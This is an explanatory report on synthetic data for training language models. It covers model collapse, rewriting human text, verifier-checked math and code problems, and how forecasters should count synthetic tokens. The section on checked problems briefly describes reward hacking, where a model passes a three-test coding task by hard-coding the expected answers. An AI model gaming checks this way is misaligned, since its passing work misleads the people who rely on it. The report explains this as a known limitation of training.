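A common argument against synthetic data rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be what a model should learn about the world, D the data it trains on and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through D, then:

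I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose the training data include the fact that a town has a mayor but not her name. The model can write a million articles that name the mayor, but the name will be a guess, and a second model trained on those articles will learn the guess. The prompt is also data, so if a user pastes in the minutes of a council meeting, the model's answer can contain the right name.

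The theorem is correct, but information can also come in from outside while a developer is making the synthetic data. A compiler can reject a program that the model wrote, a laboratory can test a molecule it proposed, a search tool can look up the mayor, and a person can pick the better of two drafts. Li, Sun and Deng call any such source an external signal, S, and the limit becomes:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

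The last term is the information the signal adds to what is already in the data. It can be small. For example, a person's choice between two drafts adds at most one bit, however long the drafts are.

A training signal that comes from the model itself adds nothing to the stock. Li, Sun and Deng had a model judge whether chatbot replies met standards it had to infer from the conversation, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed.

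The theorem also allows a model to learn more from the data it already has. A model usually absorbs much less than its training text contains, so seeing the same facts in another form can help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory does not account for this because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out every good chess strategy from the rules alone. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules and became better than any human by playing against itself, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even without new observations.

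### Free generation and model collapse

In free generation, a model writes new text from a short prompt or none, and nobody checks the result. If later models train on this text, mistakes and omissions can build up, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it mainly to sampling. Suppose a dataset has a million sentences and one of them contains a rare fact. Even a model that had learned every frequency perfectly could generate a million sentences and leave the fact out. The probability of that is:

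(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If a second model were trained only on those sentences, the fact would be missing from its training data. Rare material disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation of models.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next model on the output. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points higher when the researchers kept none of the original articles, but got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time.

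Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new set of the same size. The loss on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. To check whether the amount of text explained the difference, they also tried replacing the old stories with a purely synthetic set that grew with each generation. The loss still rose, though more slowly.

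They also analyzed a much simpler model, which fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If synthetic data replace the old data, every generation adds the same error. With a growing set of purely synthetic data, generation i adds 1/i of that amount, and if synthetic data join the original data, it adds at most 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. As multiples of the first model's error, the totals are:

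| Generations | Synthetic data replace the old | Growing set, all synthetic | Synthetic data added to the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

This is good evidence that adding synthetic text is fairly safe, but weaker evidence that it is useful. The later models also trained for longer because their datasets were larger, which could explain why the loss sometimes fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment included no human text. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, adding the synthetic pictures slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

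Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most alarming scenarios unrealistic, since those scenarios assume that developers delete all their earlier data, but they think the loss of rare material is a real danger.

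Later theoretical work also finds that collapse depends on the conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. A sudden collapse looks unlikely because AI-written web pages mostly add to human-written pages instead of replacing them, and developers keep their old crawls.

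Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested free generation in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by having a model write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on the chapters predicted human text notably worse than models trained on unfiltered web pages. A mixture with one-third chapters did better than web pages alone once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse.

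### Rewriting human text

A model can also rewrite an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Because the facts come from the document, rare ones are less likely to disappear, especially if the developer keeps the originals.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the ensembling experiments, provides the clearest measurement of the gain. The researchers started with 164,000 web documents containing 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times. They trained models with 300 million parameters on mixtures of original and rewritten text, and tested how well the models predicted other web pages. With 32 rewrites per document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that training without rewrites would have needed 1.48 times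 as much human text to reach the same loss.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so the gain can be compared with the amount of text generated:

164,000 × 32 × 708 = 3.7 billion generated tokens

200 million × 0.48 = 96 million equivalent human tokens

About 39 generated tokens had the same effect as one human token, and further rewrites would probably have added little, because the gain was leveling off. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document raised the gain to 1.64, and inserting explanations between its passages raised it to 1.80. The baseline already used the best number of epochs and strong weight decay, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

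In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues trained models on text that an earlier model of the same kind had generated freely. This improved a single model, but a large ensemble did no better than an ensemble trained on the original text. Training on rewritten text improved both the single model and the ensemble.

Other studies report larger gains in human text:

| Study | Compared with | Gain |
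|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The same text, repeated as often as useful | 1.48 to 1.80 |
| *Recycling the Web* | High-quality web pages without rewrites | About 2 |
| *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* | The same text, repeated until scores stopped improving | 3.4 to 8.6 |

*Recycling the Web* (2025) gets much of its gain from pages that filters would normally discard. In its best mixtures, 82% of the added documents were rewrites of such pages. Rewriting therefore raised the usable share of web text. A forecaster who had already assumed a high usable share would count some pages twice by adding the rewrites to the stock.

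*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports results on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning for a model with 2 billion parameters, limited to 4 billion tokens of human text. Repeating that text was equivalent to training on 21.8 billion fresh tokens, and rewriting it was equivalent to 73.9 billion, or 3.4 times as many. Part of that advantage probably reflects the format of the tests, because the rewriting turned many documents into questions and answers, which are good practice for such tests. Rewritten text gave a higher average score than 69.9 billion tokens of fresh text (58.6% against 57.8%), but fresh text did better on HellaSwag (56.5% against 53.9%), where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

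Careless rewriting can also introduce errors. In the paper's tests, an ordinary small model turned documents into questions and answers, but only 35% of the results were faithful to the source, and 57% had wrong or unsupported answers. After the model was trained to stick to the source, 96% were faithful.

Kang and colleagues found that, in long training runs, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. Their web pages were unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have achieved some of that speed-up. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on the web pages, and the best share of rewritten text was about 30%.

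*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, though it too concludes that models need original web pages for common sense and variety of language. The two studies' results probably differ because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing, and training on human writing is the best preparation for that.

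### Is the rewriter adding its own knowledge?

Most of these experiments have a weakness as evidence about the world's supply of text, because the rewriting model had usually trained on trillions of tokens and could add facts that the small dataset lacked. A leading laboratory that already has those tokens would gain nothing from the added facts.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. In one experiment, SmolLM2, a small model trained on 11 trillion tokens, rewrote educational web pages to help train a model with 22 billion parameters. The researchers measured how many bits the larger model needed to encode each byte of test text. When rewrites made up 32% of the training text, the average over 16 sources fell from 1.061 bits to 0.983. A third of that improvement came from one source,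 computer code, which SmolLM2 had been trained on much more of. On C4, a standard collection of English web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference (0.827 without them and 0.828 with them).

In their other experiment, the rewriter was the same size as the model it helped to train, and both were trained on the same 5 billion tokens. The rewriter was also trained on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, mainly to teach it to follow instructions. For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating the original text made results worse after three epochs. Mixing in rewrites gave better results than any amount of repetition at every model size they tried. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% with the least computation to 71% with the most.

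That is the best evidence so far that rewriting helps a model learn more from text it already has. Roberts and colleagues do not estimate how many additional human-written tokens would produce the same gain. They found smaller gains when they started from DCLM, which suggests that good text benefits less from rewriting. Kim and colleagues found that a larger model gained more than a small one from the same rewriter. If the rewriter's extra knowledge explained the whole gain, the larger model should have gained less.

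Rewriting also takes computation. Roberts and colleagues estimate that making a rewritten token takes 4 operations per parameter of the rewriting model, and that training on any token takes 6 per parameter of the model being trained. If the two models are the same size, making and training on a rewritten token takes two-thirds more computation than training on an original one.

### Mathematics and code

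When a program can check an answer, a developer can let the model try a problem many times and train it on the results. The simplest method is to keep the correct solutions and train on them as ordinary text. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Each attempt gets a reward, r, and the training program adjusts the model in proportion to r − b, where b is a baseline such as the average reward for that problem.

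Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is the average reward, 0.25. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75, which makes its steps more likely in future, and each wrong attempt gets a weight of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and must find harder ones as the model improves.

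This method has worked very well. Li, Sun and Deng point out that systems trained with checkers reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The method also needs very little human text, as with DeepSeek's R1. But R1 started from a model already trained on a large body of ordinary text, and without that training it would have solved too few problems to learn from.

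The supply of tasks and the quality of the checkers limit how much synthetic data can add to the stock. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset from the company Pleias. Its arithmetic problems come from about 3,000 templates, in which a program changes the numbers and recalculates the answer, so the supply of problems is endless but includes only about 3,000 kinds. A checker can also accept bad work. If a programming task has only three tests, a model can pass by writing code that returns the three expected answers. Li, Sun and Deng argue that models tend to learn the simplest pattern that earns the reward, so gaps in checking matter more as training continues.

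### Subjects where answers are hard to check

No program can reliably decide whether an essay on the causes of a war is right. Developers can use another model as the checker, but then the checker's knowledge becomes the limit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering synthetic data through a checker helps at first, but that over many rounds the model converges on the checker's knowledge. A biased checker leads the model away from the truth. Li, Sun and Deng are more optimistic, arguing that a fixed set of written standards can work as an external signal even if it is imprecise, as long as it doesn't change along with the model.

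Practice in reasoning may carry over to other subjects, but it can't supply missing facts. To test what reasoning adds, the Pleias researchers removed the worked reasoning from SYNTH and retrained a model with 600 million parameters. Its score on questions about nuclear science fell 10 points, while its recall of facts hardly changed. The full dataset has almost 80 billion tokens but draws on only 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources. The model trained on it came within 0.7 points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on open-ended tests, but did much worse on tests that require the kind of broad knowledge found across the web.

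Roberts and colleagues found the same difference between subjects. When the 3-billion-parameter model had only 5 billion tokens of human text, mixtures with rewrites did better in mathematics and code at every level of computation. On general question answering, the original text alone was better until the model had used about six epochs' worth of computation. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the success of synthetic data in mathematics and programming would extend to ordinary language. Rewriting has partly extended it, but the gains in ordinary language are closer to a factor of two than to the enormous expansion possible for problems with checkable answers.

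### What developers disclose

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives the most detailed disclosure of synthetic data. Arcee's data supplier generated about 6.5 trillion tokens by rewriting web pages, plus 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of this went into the 20-trillion-token mixture from which Arcee drew its training data, 41% of the mixture was synthetic. Most of the synthetic text was rewritten from web pages, so it depended on human documents.

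Other developers list synthetic text among their sources, as Alibaba does for Qwen3. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. *It's All Training* says that recent models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Nvidia rely on some form of rewriting.

Developers can also get synthetic text from each other's datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets, and part of the Nemotron web data is synthetic. A developer could therefore use a lot of synthetic text without generating any. Adding up what each company generates would miss this text, while adding up what each company trains on would count it several times.

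### Three ways to count it

A forecaster could add synthetic data to the stock as tokens, treat it as a multiplier on human text or list it as a separate resource. Kim and colleagues' simplest experiment, with 32 rewrites of each document, gives very different entries under the three conventions:

| Convention | Entry for 200 million tokens of human text |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.2 billion + 3.7 billion = 3.9 billion tokens |
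| Multiplier | 0.2 billion × 1.48 = 0.3 billion equivalent human tokens |
| Separate resource | 0.2 billion human tokens, with 3.7 billion rewritten tokens listed apart, at a cost of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations |

(The cost assumes that the rewriter, with 8 billion parameters, reads each document 32 times and uses two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes.)

Counting tokens makes the stock look almost 20 times larger, though the models learned only as much as they would have from 48% more human text. That error would distort a forecast of when the data will run out. Suppose the effective stock is 150 trillion tokens and demand grows 2.4-fold a year. A twentyfold increase in the stock would delay exhaustion by about three and a half years, while a 1.48-fold increase would delay it by less than six months. Even the 3.4-fold gain from rewriting in the 2-billion-parameter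 experiment would delay it by only a year and a half.

Rewritten text is best counted as a multiplier on the stock of human text, because the gain depends on having human text to rewrite. The multiplier should include only the gain beyond what repeating the original text would give, and should exclude any part that comes from the rewriter's own training data. Both measured gains come from datasets of at most 4 billion tokens, so applying them to a stock of 150 trillion is a large extrapolation.

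A multiplier makes no sense for checked problems. Dividing R1's trillions of generated tokens by the tens of millions of human ones would give a multiplier of around 100,000, which does not apply to text such as history books. Checked problems belong in a separate account that lists the number of tasks, the share at a useful difficulty, the reliability of the checker and the computation per attempt.

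Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of one million problems, using 5,000 tokens per attempt. It generates 80 billion tokens, but the checker returns only 16 million verdicts of at most one bit each, which is at most 2 megabytes of outside information. If half of the problems are too easy or too hard, the model learns nothing from half of its attempts. The 80 billion tokens mainly measure how much computation the developer used.

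Freely generated text that nobody has checked should not count toward the stock. It can improve a training mixture, as Kang and colleagues' textbook chapters did, but no study here has measured a reliable gain expressed in human tokens.

If an estimate of the stock counts only human text, the estimate of demand should too. A forecaster who compares all of Trinity Large's training tokens, including synthetic ones, with a stock of human text will expect that text to run out earlier than it actually will.
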